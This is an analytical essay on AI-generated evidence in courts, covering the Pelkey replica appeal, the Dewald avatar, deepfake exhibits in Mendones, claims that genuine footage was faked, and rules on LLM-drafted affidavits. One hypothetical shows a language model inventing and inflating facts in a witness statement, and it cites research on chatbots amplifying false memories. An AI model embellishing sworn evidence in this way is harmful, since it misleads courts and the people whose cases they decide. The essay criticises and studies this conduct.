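The video began with a disclaimer, but the panel pointed to the replica's later claim to be "a true representation" of Pelkey and wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error."

This disclaimer's wording gave the judges some support. Even the warning was in Pelkey's voice and in the first person, and it did not mention that someone else had chosen the words. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) quotes it as saying "I'm a version of Chris Pelkey." It would have been clearer if Wales had appeared as herself and explained that she wrote everything the replica was about to say and that her brother never saw any of it.

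It is less clear that such a notice would also have failed, because "that error" could mean two things. If it means the replica's claim to be a true representation, Wales could have cut that line and written a better warning. If it means attributing invented words to a victim, no warning would help. Brown reads the decision the second way, and the panel's absolute wording supports him.

Lang's remarks are the best evidence for the stronger view. He seems to have understood that the family wrote the words, but he still described the forgiveness as Pelkey's own. Better disclosure would have told him little he did not already know. This is only one judge's reaction, and experiments are needed to show how often viewers discount a labelled video.

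### Reliance and prejudice

An error at sentencing doesn't matter if the judge paid no attention to it. The panel easily concluded that Lang had paid attention to the video, because Lang had praised it from the bench. Before any appeal judge looked at the case, Gattuso had told OPB that she knew the video "would have an impact on everyone including the shooter".

Prejudice was a harder question. The panel conceded that it could not tell exactly how the video had affected the length of the sentence, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". It concluded that the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair, which is close to the wording of the Supreme Court's safeguard in *Payne*. But evidence can play a role in a sentence without harming the defendant, and the replica had spoken of forgiveness, which a defendant would normally want a judge to rely on.

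The length of the sentence weakens this objection. Lang imposed the longest manslaughter term he could, so the replica's kindness cannot have shortened it, though the video may have lengthened it.

A reasonable judge could also have imposed a shorter term, since even the State had asked for only nine years. If Horcasitas had to show only that, he had a good case. He did not have to prove that the video added 18 months.

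The video may have helped Horcasitas in another way. If its talk of forgiveness persuaded Lang to run the endangerment and manslaughter terms concurrently, it saved Horcasitas about two years. The panel vacated only the manslaughter sentence, and the published accounts don't show that it weighed this possible benefit. The State could fairly complain that the defendant kept that benefit.

Courts also have a principled reason not to treat merciful replicas differently. Arizona's Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Lynn v. Reinstein* (2003), after a gunman killed Duane Lynn's wife at a homeowners' meeting. Lynn wanted to tell the jury that he preferred a life sentence to death. The court refused to let him because the rule against victims' sentencing opinions in capital cases also applied to requests for leniency. If courts admitted only merciful replicas, families who wanted a harsh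 sentence would have an obvious complaint, and trial judges would have to decide whether each script was merciful enough to admit.

### Judges and juries

Wales reasonably defends the video by pointing out that no jury saw it. She told Gault that the family made it only after the guilty verdict and did not offer it as evidence. Lang was an experienced judge whose job was to listen to distressed people and then apply a statute.

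In *State v. Beaty* (1988), the Arizona Supreme Court presumed that a judge in a capital case can set aside irrelevant, inflammatory and emotional material unless there is proof to the contrary. *Rose* was decided later, when juries rather than judges set capital sentences in Arizona. The panel in *Horcasitas* therefore took a comparison from jury sentencing and applied it to a judge sitting alone.

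Lang's remarks justify that step because they are the sort of proof to the contrary that *Beaty* allows for. They show that this judge openly treated the replica's words as information about Pelkey's character and attitude, but not that judges in general are as easily moved as jurors.

An appeals court has to guess what affected a jury's sentence, because juries don't have to explain their decisions. Judges usually explain their sentences, and their remarks can lead an appeals court to vacate them. In *State v. Stevenson* (2026), the defendant's lawyer found nothing worth arguing, but the Arizona Court of Appeals asked for briefs on whether the trial judge's comments about Stevenson's lack of remorse and failure to admit guilt were fundamental error. The court affirmed the convictions and vacated the sentences.

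If Lang had thanked the family, said nothing about the video and imposed the same 10.5 years, Horcasitas would probably have lost, because nobody could have shown that the video affected the sentence. The case might therefore teach cautious judges to say less, which would make later sentences harder to review but no fairer. It would be safer for judges to decide whether the law allows a replica before they watch it. They would need advance notice to do so, and Arizona does not require victims to give it.

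### What the ruling covers

Lawyers have described the decision in different ways. In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), Phoenix attorney Josh Kolsrud emphasised unfair prejudice and said the appeals judges saw dangers that had not been apparent to Lang. Brown emphasises attribution. Both explanations lead to the same result for a replica with an invented script, but to different results when the words are real.

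If Wales had used the same cloned voice to read the statement her brother wrote while he was alive, this would probably be allowed on Brown's account, since the words are Pelkey's and the video attributes them to him. It would be doubtful on Kolsrud's account, because a dead man who seems to be reading aloud may move a judge just as much when the words are his own. The software would also have supplied a tone of voice that Pelkey never used for those sentences. A careful judge would probably read the statement on paper instead of watching the video.

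A family might instead present a silent replica, such as a photograph animated so that the victim turns and smiles, or a depiction of a murdered child as she might have looked at 20. Neither attributes words to anyone, so the objection about interpretive distance mostly doesn't apply. But both depict something that never happened, and the panel criticised the Pelkey video because it "does not reflect actual events", a phrase that would exclude both replicas if read literally.

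It also seems to exclude things courts have accepted for years, such as a portrait painted from memory. The phrase makes more sense as part of the comparison with *Rose* than as a general rule.

The decision has little bearing on living victims. A woman who lost her speech in an assault might type her statement and have a clone of her old voice deliver it. Nothing in the panel's reasoning counts against this, because the words are hers, not her family's guess at what she would say, and she is there to confirm them.

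However, the reasoning does not depend on AI. An actor who resembled Pelkey, wore his clothes, and spoke Wales's script in the first person would remove the same interpretive distance. Families haven't generally tried this, presumably because it would seem grotesque, and a judge would see at once that the man was an actor. Software made the performance cheap and convincing enough for a grieving family to think of it as a tribute.

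The safest reading of the ruling is that an Arizona judge may not rely on a replica that presents invented first-person statements as a dead victim's own. This reading would still allow some replicas, but a prosecutor who wants a sentence upheld on appeal has good reason to ask the family not to use one.

### The family's response and the new sentencing

Wales told Gault that the family respects the ruling, according to Bot Mutiny, but she doesn't seem to agree with it. She told KYMA that people are uncomfortable with new things and can be scared of them, and that the video had achieved her goal, "which was to humanize Chris".

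Her defence rests partly on emotion. She asked Gault whether anyone leaves a film complaining that it was too powerful, but filmgoers don't decide how long somebody spends in prison. She said it is hard to convey 37 years of a life in a two-hour hearing. Few people would disagree, but the panel let her keep the real footage, which also humanised him.

She also compared AI video with photography, which she said took about 15 years and five landmark cases to be accepted by American courts. Judges may well become more comfortable with synthetic video too, but photographs became acceptable largely because a witness could testify that the picture matched the scene. No witness can testify that the video matches Pelkey's opinion of the man who killed him, however realistic the software becomes.

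Wales plans to travel from New York for the new hearing. She will give her own victim impact statement again and then, if necessary, read the script she wrote for the replica. She describes this as "legally lawful", and she is very probably right. Arizona gives her a right to be heard, and the Federal Rules of Evidence and their state equivalents don't prevent such a reading at sentencing. A judge who hears her read the script will also know that the words are hers and not the victim's, a distinction the video obscured.

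Some doubt remains because the panel also called the content Wales's imaginings, and that will still be true when she reads it. A defence lawyer could argue that a court should not lengthen a sentence because of unverifiable speculation, whoever delivers it. A court is unlikely to accept that argument because it would also apply to a large share of ordinary victim impact statements. Wales could weaken the argument further by putting the script into the third person and dropping the claim that her brother still held his belief after the shooting.

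Gault reported that Lang will conduct the resentencing. Because he has already seen the video, the new hearing will rely on the presumption that judges can disregard improper material. The defence could ask for a different judge. Arizona's rules generally prevent a harsher sentence after a successful appeal, so Horcasitas faces between seven and 10.5 years for manslaughter. If Lang imposes 10.5 years again, he will need to explain the sentence without referring to the replica.

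The State had 30 days from the decision to ask the Arizona Supreme Court for review, or longer if it first asked the appeals court to reconsider. Reports from the first week of October mention no request and no firm resentencing date, and no outlet appears to have reported either since.

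## Undisclosed synthetic speakers in a New York appeal and a California lawsuit

The Pelkey video opened with a disclaimer, so Judge Lang knew he was watching a replica. Judges in New York and California also watched synthetic speakers in 2025, but without being told that they were synthetic. Jerome Dewald, who was arguing his own appeal in New York, played a video of an AI-generated man. The judges scolded Dewald and then heard his argument. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil suit in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs filed AI-generated videos of a supposed witness, and the judge dismissed the case.

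### Dewald's avatar

Dewald, the plaintiff in an employment dispute, had appealed without a lawyer to the First Department of New York's Appellate Division, which hears appeals from trial courts in Manhattan and the Bronx. At an appeal, the judges read written arguments, then give each side a short time to speak and answer questions. Witnesses don't testify. Dewald asked to use an audio-video presentation as part of his turn, and the court agreed, according to Zelle LLP's *AI Update*.

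On 26 March 2025, Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels announced that the court would hear the video. It showed a youthful man in a shirt and sweater, who said "May it please the court" and introduced himself as "a humble pro se", meaning someone without a lawyer. Within seconds, Manzanet-Daniels interrupted to ask if this was counsel for the case. Dewald answered, "I generated that. That's not a real person" (Neumeister, *A man who used an AI avatar in court*, 2025).

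"It would have been nice to know that when you made your application," she told him. She called for someone to shut off the video and said she did not appreciate being misled. Then she let Dewald make the argument himself.

Dewald told Neumeister that he tends to mumble and stumble over his words, and that he thought an avatar would do better. He had first tried to make a digital replica of himself with a San Francisco company's product, but couldn't get it to work before the hearing, so he used an invented face. He later wrote to the court to apologise and said he had meant no harm. Neumeister mentions no penalty beyond the scolding, and the appeal was still pending in early April 2025.

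The synthetic speaker in Dewald's video was not a digital replica and needed no one's consent, because it wasn't meant to be recognised as any particular person. The argument was Dewald's own, and he was in the courtroom to confirm that. He failed only on disclosure. He had told the court that he would play a video, but not that the speaker was synthetic, and the judges presumably expected a recording of Dewald.

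The avatar upset the judges partly because courts generally let people speak only for themselves or through a licensed lawyer. Manzanet-Daniels's question about counsel shows that she couldn't tell which of these she was watching. The use of a synthetic speaker didn't weaken the legal argument itself, since an appeal turns on the law and on what happened in the trial court. Zelle LLP describes Dewald as trying to use the avatar as his counsel. That description is harsher than his own account and doesn't quite fit the script, in which an invented man called himself pro se and so falsely claimed to be the litigant, not a lawyer.

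The judges had also relied on Dewald's application when they allowed the video. If judges can't trust what applicants tell them about a video, they have to watch every video in advance or refuse them all, which will make it harder for the next litigant who has a good reason to play a recording.

If Dewald had managed to make a replica of himself, the judges might not have noticed. They would have heard his own argument in something like his own voice, and the only false impression would have been that he is a fluent speaker. That hardly matters in an appeal, but it would matter a lot at a trial. Jurors are supposed to watch how a witness answers, and a replica that removes the witness's hesitation removes some of the evidence they use to decide whether to believe the witness.

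Dewald could have avoided the problem by disclosing the avatar in his application, though the court might then have refused the request. Courts do not object to avatars as such. In the same month, Arizona's Supreme Court began using two, named Daniel and Victoria, to summarise its rulings for the public on its website. Nobody seems to have complained of being misled, because the court announced that they were avatars and neither represents a particular person.

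Daniel Shin, who researches court technology at William & Mary Law School, told Neumeister that something like Dewald's video was inevitable. He thought a lawyer would be unlikely to try it, since lawyers owe courts a duty of candour and can lose their licences. People without lawyers usually get no instructions about synthetic video when they ask to address a court. Courts could address this by asking about synthetic video on the request form.

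### The witness in *Mendones*

Ariel and Maridol Mendones, the plaintiffs in the California case, were also representing themselves, as Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* noted. In March 2025 they moved for summary judgment, asking Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial on the ground that the important facts were not in real dispute. A judge decides such a motion largely on paper, so a party can win with a false exhibit before anyone has cross-examined the person in it.

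Their exhibits included two videos, 6A and 6C, that purported to show a person named Geri Haas testifying. Kolakowski suspected that someone had altered or generated these and seven other exhibits. Her order of 9 September 2025 explains her reasoning and is quoted at length in eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) and in an article by Berman, who writes about electronic evidence.

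She noticed that the face in the videos had almost no expression and that the footage looped. The speaker talked in a monotone, did not pause where a person would, chose odd words and generally seemed "robotic", and the mouth movements did not match the sound. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a fuzzy face that blinks now and then and, after a jarring cut, repeats the same movements.

Taken alone, these signs would be a weak basis for a finding of fraud. Many real people become stiff and speak flatly when they read a prepared statement to a camera. Parkinson's disease can leave a face nearly motionless, and a poor internet connection can put sound and lips out of step. Kolakowski had stronger evidence in exhibit 36, which the plaintiffs had also submitted and which appeared to show the real Haas in an ordinary interaction. She compared accent, cadence, volume, word choice, pauses, gestures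 and facial expression, and found them "vastly different". The person in exhibits 6A and 6C bore only "a passing resemblance" to the person in exhibit 36.

Other exhibits had cruder faults. In pictures supposedly taken by a Ring home security camera, the background was in black and white but the man in front of it was in colour, and Kolakowski concluded that someone had stitched him in. The plaintiffs also filed screenshots of two group chats, which they said came from Instagram and from Zoom on an iPhone, but the menu bars at the bottom looked like the same app. In the supposed Zoom chat, the text's font, size and spacing were off, which suggested that somebody had changed the names and messages. Image-editing software could do most of this long before generative AI, and Kolakowski allowed for that by finding that the chats were AI products "or, at least, were materially altered".

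At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones mentioned that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or could not be contacted. Kolakowski wrote that this reinforced her suspicion. On 11 July she ordered the plaintiffs to show cause why she should not end their case and to answer a list of questions under oath.

### What the metadata showed

Maridol Mendones declared in her answers that AI had been used in all of videos 6A to 6D, but she blamed Haas, who she said had provided the testimonial. According to 6A's *metadata*, the information stored in a file about how it was created, such as the date, camera and software, the video came from the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Kolakowski pointed out that Apple Intelligence, Apple's package of AI features, requires iOS 18 and a far newer phone. She concluded that Mendones's explanation for the robotic speaker was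 unbelievable.

Berman compares this with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a federal case in which a defence expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji that appeared in an alleged message. The comparison makes the *Mendones* reasoning look stronger than it is. An iPhone's operating system draws its own emoji, so the expert's point was decisive. In *Mendones*, the phone's age rules out Apple's built-in tools but little else, because in 2025 anyone with a web browser could upload a photograph to a commercial service and get back a video of a talking head.

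The metadata also hurt the plaintiffs because it listed a phone's rear camera as the source. A video of a synthetic person is unlikely to have such metadata unless someone filmed a screen or tampered with the metadata. Kolakowski suspected tampering because she found entries that metadata doesn't normally contain, including an assertion of copyright, and she thought that someone with editing access had added material later. But if someone edited the metadata, it is poor evidence of which phone was involved, and her argument about the iPhone begins by "assuming the veracity of the metadata".

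The finding of fabrication does not depend on any of this. Mendones had said under oath that AI was used in the videos, and the plaintiffs had offered them to the court as Haas's testimony. The parties still disputed who had made the videos and whether the plaintiffs knew. Kolakowski decided that question mostly on credibility, and she did not believe the plaintiffs.

A sworn declaration from Haas would have been more useful than the metadata, because only Haas could say whether the words were true, who had written them, and whether anyone had permission to use Haas's face. The quoted parts of the order contain nothing from Haas, so whether Haas consented is unknown.

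### Why the judge dismissed the case

Kolakowski considered several punishments. A fine seemed inadequate, because earlier cases in which courts had fined people for misusing AI involved citations to invented precedents, which an opponent can check quickly. She wrote that deepfakes damage a court's ability to do justice and public confidence in it, and require "under-resourced and overworked courts" to check exhibits before trial.

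The judge could have excluded the fabricated exhibits (an evidence sanction) or treated the facts they were meant to prove as settled against the plaintiffs (an issue sanction). She rejected both because they would reach only the fakes that someone had identified, while others "might sneak through", and called such a sanction "effectively toothless". A forger who risks losing only the forgery is no worse off for having tried.

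The order to show cause had also raised the possibility of referring the plaintiffs to the district attorney. Kolakowski decided that a criminal referral would be "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". A prosecution could put the plaintiffs in prison but would still leave the defendants facing a lawsuit full of suspect exhibits.

That left a *terminating sanction*, which ends the case. Kolakowski issued a tentative ruling imposing one. The plaintiffs contested it but did not attend the hearing on 9 September. She confirmed the ruling and dismissed the action *with prejudice*, so they can't bring the same claims again.

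Dismissal is a heavy penalty for people without a lawyer, who may have had a real grievance despite the false exhibits. The best argument for it is that Kolakowski couldn't separate the honest part of the plaintiffs' evidence from the rest. She remained suspicious of four more exhibits, but wrote that the court did not have "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse them, and she had no reason to make the defendants pay an expert to do it. She had also given the plaintiffs a list of questions, two months and a hearing in which to explain themselves, a procedure more worth copying than her advice about iPhones.

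The plaintiffs asked Kolakowski to reconsider, arguing, according to Futurism, that she had failed to prove her case against the exhibits. But the plaintiffs, who offered the exhibits, had the burden of authenticating them. Published accounts mention no appeal.

### What a label would have changed

Thomson Reuters calls deepfakes like the Haas videos "unacknowledged AI-generated evidence," but a label would not have corrected the plaintiffs' mistake. Even if they had marked the videos as AI-made, Kolakowski would have had no testimony from Haas, only an unsworn script of unknown authorship read by an AI-generated likeness. Dewald's video, if labeled, would have been a good legal argument in an unusual format.

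The cases differ because the New York judges needed legal arguments, which they could check against the statutes, while Kolakowski needed testimony from someone who had seen or heard something. A label can disclose that a witness is synthetic, but it can't supply the real witness's memory of events. The plaintiffs could have used a synthetic presenter to read out a declaration that Haas had written and signed, but only the declaration would have been evidence.

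Dewald told the truth as soon as anyone asked, whereas the *Mendones* plaintiffs admitted using AI only after a court order and gave an account the judge did not believe.

### How long visible signs will last

Both courts detected the synthetic speaker by looking at it. Manzanet-Daniels needed a few seconds, and it helped that the man on the screen was plainly not the man who had filed the appeal. Kolakowski had a looping video and a genuine one to compare it with. Neither case is much of a guide to what happens when the fake is convincing, and by late 2026 convincing fakes cost little to make. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, told federal rulemakers in October that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media.

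Detection software isn't a dependable substitute. According to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, these tools can be very accurate on clean test files but fail on ordinary ones, and even a simple filter can defeat them. Anna Blackburne-Rigsby, chief judge of the District of Columbia's highest court, described a litigant who suspects the other side's evidence and worries, "does the judge know?"

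The *Mendones* case shows that a judge can spot a bad fake, but it is weak evidence about how often courts catch fabricated testimony, because no court opinion identifies the fakes that succeed. A survey of federal judges that found few deepfake challenges has the same limitation, since it could count only the items that somebody questioned.

### An informant's recordings in Texas

The survey found one case with much worse consequences than a dismissed lawsuit. In *United States v. Hernandez*, in the federal court for the Western District of Texas, a confidential informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after giving prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that the government dropped the case against that person without explaining why, and that it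 came out only at the informant's sentencing hearing that the evidence was false.

Nobody has shown that generative AI produced the recordings. Brinsa, a consultant, makes this point and adds that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed them. The informant may have used a voice clone, but could also have edited a real recording, had a friend play a part, or lied about who was speaking. The case appears in discussions of deepfakes because it came to light while researchers were asking judges about them. It is good evidence that fabricated recordings can get an innocent person charged, but it doesn't show how often AI is responsible.

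The authentication rules probably would not have helped, even if they had been stricter. A federal indictment comes from a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear the prosecutor's evidence in private, with no judge or defence lawyer in the room. As at sentencing, most of the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply there. The accused therefore could not challenge the recordings until after being charged, and a person who is charged can lose a job or be jailed long before trial. Draft Rule 901(c), which would set out how to challenge suspected AI fabrications, governs what evidence a court may admit, so it would not require an investigator to check a file from an informant.

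An investigator is better placed than a court to do that. The government can ask for the original device, find out where the informant was that day, and look for other records of the same conversation. An informant often has something to gain from pleasing the people who run the case, which is a reason for suspicion unrelated to software.

### Genuine recordings called fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can claim that a genuine recording is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend* in 2018. Making this claim requires no technical skill, and a false accusation of forgery can be as expensive to answer as a true one.

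Police charged the accused in *R. v. Medow* (Ontario Court of Justice, 2025) with impersonating an officer, obstructing an officer, and assaulting an officer and causing bodily harm, after he became involved in another motorist's traffic stop. The officer's body camera and patrol car camera recorded the whole encounter. At trial, the accused suggested that someone had altered the footage, or that it was a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him, according to the Canadian Technology Law Association's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026).

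Justice Brock Jones took *judicial notice* that realistic deepfakes are widespread, meaning he accepted this as common knowledge without requiring proof, and he called them a potentially serious concern for the justice system. But he declined to infer that anyone had altered this video to incriminate the accused, as Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson explain in *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (2026).

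The prevalence of deepfakes slightly raises the odds that any recording is fake, but it gives no reason to doubt one recording more than another. The accused needed evidence that this footage in particular was fake, and the facts were against him. Two cameras had recorded the events from different positions, so a forger would have had to alter both recordings to match and get them into police storage without leaving a trace.

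Canada's threshold for authenticating an electronic document is low, much like the federal one in the United States. A judge decides whether to admit digital evidence at a separate hearing called a *voir dire*, and Jones warned that courts must keep this hearing from becoming meaningless as fakes improve. In *R. v. Aslami* (2021), before today's video generators existed, Justice Nordheimer of the Ontario Court of Appeal said that some digital evidence may need an expert because there were "too many ways" to make it look like something else.

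Requiring an expert for every disputed clip would be a heavy burden, including on honest parties. In Kyle Rittenhouse's 2021 trial in Wisconsin, for example, the prosecutor wanted to enlarge part of a video already in evidence by pinching an iPad's screen. The defence objected that Apple's zoom function uses AI to manipulate the picture. The judge ruled that the prosecution had to prove otherwise through an expert. It had none ready, so the jury did not see the enlarged image. Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, treats this as an example of the deepfake defence, in which a party attacks an item's authenticity without a factual basis.

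The example is imperfect because nobody claimed that the underlying video was fake, and software that enlarges a picture does have to add some pixels. It would have been reasonable to ask how many, and whether they affected what the prosecutor wanted the jury to see. But the defence only had to raise the possibility that the zoom had changed something important, in the middle of a trial when the prosecution had no time to answer.

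American judges have ways to stop lawyers from suggesting without basis that evidence is fake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives two examples in its notes on deepfakes. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case, and the court thought it would only confuse the jury. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors with no basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but the trial court then set the judgment aside.

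Checking evidence against other sources often settles whether it is authentic more cheaply than hiring an expert. In *Breton v. Ministry of Health and Social Services* (2025), a Quebec tribunal admitted some openly AI-generated documents, partly because it had enough source documents to check them against. The tribunal was applying the looser rules of administrative law, but the method also works for suspected fakes. Footage from a second camera, a phone company's record or a witness who was present can support a genuine recording without forensic analysis.

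Requiring a specific reason to doubt evidence is harder on someone who is right that it is fake. The innocent person in the Texas case presumably knew at once that the recordings were false, but may at first have had only a denial to offer, as a guilty person would. An alibi or a location record could supply a reason, as could the original file, if the government had it and handed it over. People in that position need early access to the evidence and enough money to hire someone to examine it. Kolakowski's court had no money for that work, and most people accused of crimes have none either.

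## Affidavits, references and police reports drafted by a language model

Language models also draft affidavits, character references and police reports that real people sign. These documents seem much safer than the videos in *Mendones*, because the signer usually means to be honest and can answer questions later. But they are probably far more common, and a judge can't check them for lip movements that don't match the sound, as with a video.

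### What the signer promises

Most witnesses in English civil cases sign a witness statement instead of an affidavit. It ends with a statement of truth, and anyone who signs without honestly believing the contents risks punishment for contempt of court. As with an affidavit, someone else may draft it if the witness checks and adopts the text. Dolan and Hill (2026) write in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that the draft must also match the witness's own "uninfluenced" evidence and keep to facts.

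The signer therefore vouches for the facts and for having personal knowledge of them. If software guesses that the headlights were off and Lewis, the witness in the earlier hypothetical crash, swears to it on that basis, his statement is worthless as evidence from him even if the guess is right.

English civil courts also expect a statement to be in the witness's "own words" where practicable. A witness's wording helps a judge see how much the witness understood. A mechanic and a passer-by, for example, will describe the same engine noise differently. The White Book, the standard guide to English civil procedure, concludes that this rule generally seems to preclude drafting with generative AI, according to *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales.

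A language model told to write a complete affidavit about a car crash may well fill gaps in the witness's account, such as whether the headlights were on, with details that are common in such affidavits. A solicitor can ask the witness about a missing detail. A language model can ask too, and current ones often do if the user tells them to.

### From notes to a finished statement

Suppose Lewis typed these notes on his phone after the crash:

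> Fri, walking home, 11ish. Car came round corner fast, hit man crossing. Driver got out, unsteady. Said he didn't see him or something. Felt sick after.

He later asks a language model to turn them into a statement for court. In the result below, italics mark everything that his notes don't support:

> I was walking home at approximately 11 p.m. on Friday when I *clearly* saw a car take the corner *well above the speed limit*, *with its headlights off*, and hit a man *on the pedestrian crossing*. The driver got out. He was unsteady on his feet and *appeared to be intoxicated*. He *told me, "I didn't see him."* I felt sick afterwards, and *what I saw that night still haunts me*.

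The model invented the headlights. It also turned "fast" into a comparison with a speed limit that Lewis may not know. In his notes the man was crossing the road, but in the draft he is on a pedestrian crossing. Drivers usually have to give way there, so the change could settle who was at fault.

Other changes make Lewis sound more certain than he was. The model added that he saw the crash clearly, removed his "or something", and turned his rough memory of the driver's remark into an exact quotation, apparently addressed to him. The last clause describes lasting distress, though Lewis reported only feeling sick.

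"Intoxicated" is the most awkward addition because the driver really was drunk. If Lewis mentioned the arrest when he asked for the draft, the model may have inferred the drunkenness from it. A judge would then count Lewis as an independent witness to the drunkenness, when he had only noticed that the driver was unsteady.

Lewis could read this draft twice and sign it in good faith, because people check drafts for mistakes and this one might not seem to contain any. To catch the additions, he would have to go through it phrase by phrase, asking whether he had said each thing and how he knew it.

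The draft may also change Lewis's memory. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested something similar in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024). They showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked some of them questions, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a written survey. The researchers misled people deliberately, so the result shows how strong the effect can be, not how often an ordinary draft causes it. But if Lewis comes to remember dark headlights, cross-examination will be much less useful, because he will believe what he says.

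### A character reference in Canberra

In *DPP v Khan* (2024), Justice David Mossop of the Australian Capital Territory's Supreme Court was sentencing a man whose lawyers had supplied character references, including one from the offender's brother. It said the writer had known him "personally and professionally for an extended period" and praised him at length for keeping streets and driveways clean, according to LSJ's *ChatGPT infiltrates Australian courtroom*.

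Mossop pointed out that one would expect Khan's brother to mention that they were brothers. He accepted that Khan might be committed to cleanliness, but found the repetitive, non-specific praise "strongly suggestive of the involvement of a large language model". Defence counsel said the writer had used computer translation, and Mossop accepted that something might have been lost in the process. He gave the reference little weight. He also said lawyers should find out whether anyone has used a language model to write or rewrite a reference, so that they can tell the court.

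Prose style is weak evidence of who wrote something, because many people write stiff, repetitive references without help, particularly in a second language. The missing mention of the family relationship was a much better clue, since translation can garble a sentence about being someone's brother but doesn't usually delete it. Khan may have had a brother who thought well of him and would have said so in a few clumsy lines, and the court would have learned more from those.

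### The ban in New South Wales

Since February 2025, a practice note setting out procedure in the Supreme Court of New South Wales has barred AI-generated content from affidavits, witness statements, character references and other material meant to reflect a witness's evidence. The note, published in the NSW Government Gazette as *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that such documents should contain "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content".

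The state's Land and Environment Court issued its own version, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (Preston, 2025), signed by its chief judge. It forbids using AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" what a witness says. Every affidavit must also state that nobody used generative AI to produce its content. In exceptional cases, a party can ask permission to use AI for an attachment to an affidavit, but must name the program and version and explain the benefit.

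The rule would cover all the additions to Lewis's notes, along with harmless changes of wording. He could still use software for transcription, spelling or grammar. AI is also allowed for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting, so he could use it to put his messages from that night in chronological order.

Brett McGrath, then president of the Law Society of NSW, said in the society's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice* that the rules would help prevent "the contamination of witness statements with material not properly in evidence". The Local Court of New South Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adopted the Supreme Court's note for all Local Court proceedings from 12 January 2026. The legal publisher By Lawyers also lists a new court rule, 35.3B, on generative AI in affidavits.

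Courts will struggle to enforce the ban, because a judge who suspects a breach usually has only the prose as evidence, as Mossop did. The required statement at least means that a dishonest signer has to make a specific false claim. It is less likely to help with careless signers, because law firms will put the sentence in their templates and a witness who skims the rest of the document will skim that too.

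### A victim's statement written by Copilot

England's Court of Appeal considered a much worse document in *R v Gibson*, decided on 22 September 2026. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property, and was serving 44 months. A police officer had prepared the *victim personal statement*, the English counterpart of a victim impact statement, by uploading the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft's Copilot.

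Dolan and Hill quote the officer's instructions, in which the officer asked for a statement that "meets the higher harm category for sentencing" and pasted in part of the sentencing guideline. English judges set a sentence partly by how much harm the crime did, so the officer was choosing the sentence first and then asking for evidence to support it. The officer also asked for "the most tear-jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep".

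The sentencing judge seems to have recognised the statement as rhetoric. The judge relied on only two facts from it, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her, and both were in her interview. The Court of Appeal therefore found that the statement had not lengthened the sentence, and Gibson lost on this point. But the court called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on such a statement in a criminal case. The officer has left frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases.

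Dolan and Hill argue that the technology was not the issue, since the officer corrupted the evidence and AI was only the means. They are right about blame. An officer could have written the same melodramatic page by hand, though it would have taken longer. The victim was also harmed, because she had a true account of her fear to give and the judge could safely use only a little of the statement that was supposed to convey it.

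The prompt made this an easy case. Without it, the Court of Appeal would have had an overly elaborate statement that was broadly consistent with the interview, and the officer could have said that the victim talked that way.

### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

*Gibson* was a criminal case. For civil cases in England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council proposed a rule in February 2026 that borrowed heavily from the rules in New South Wales. Lawyers would have had to declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence.

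That draft required no declaration for statements used before trial, provided a named lawyer took responsibility for them. The council saw little difference between these and a lawyer's written argument. The exemption seems misplaced, because judges often decide applications before trial on paper, as Judge Kolakowski was being asked to do in *Mendones*, and a witness's statement needs more checking when nobody cross-examines the witness.

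Responses to the consultation were divided. According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026), people worried that AI could reshape or embellish evidence in ways that were not immediately obvious. The working group also recognised that many of these worries were old ones about how lawyers prepare witnesses, and that statements of truth and cross-examination might already be enough.

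The final report, published at the end of October 2026, moved the declaration from the lawyer to the witness. A *witness of fact* (an ordinary witness who reports events) would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) quotes the working group as saying that its focus is on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) adds that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool.

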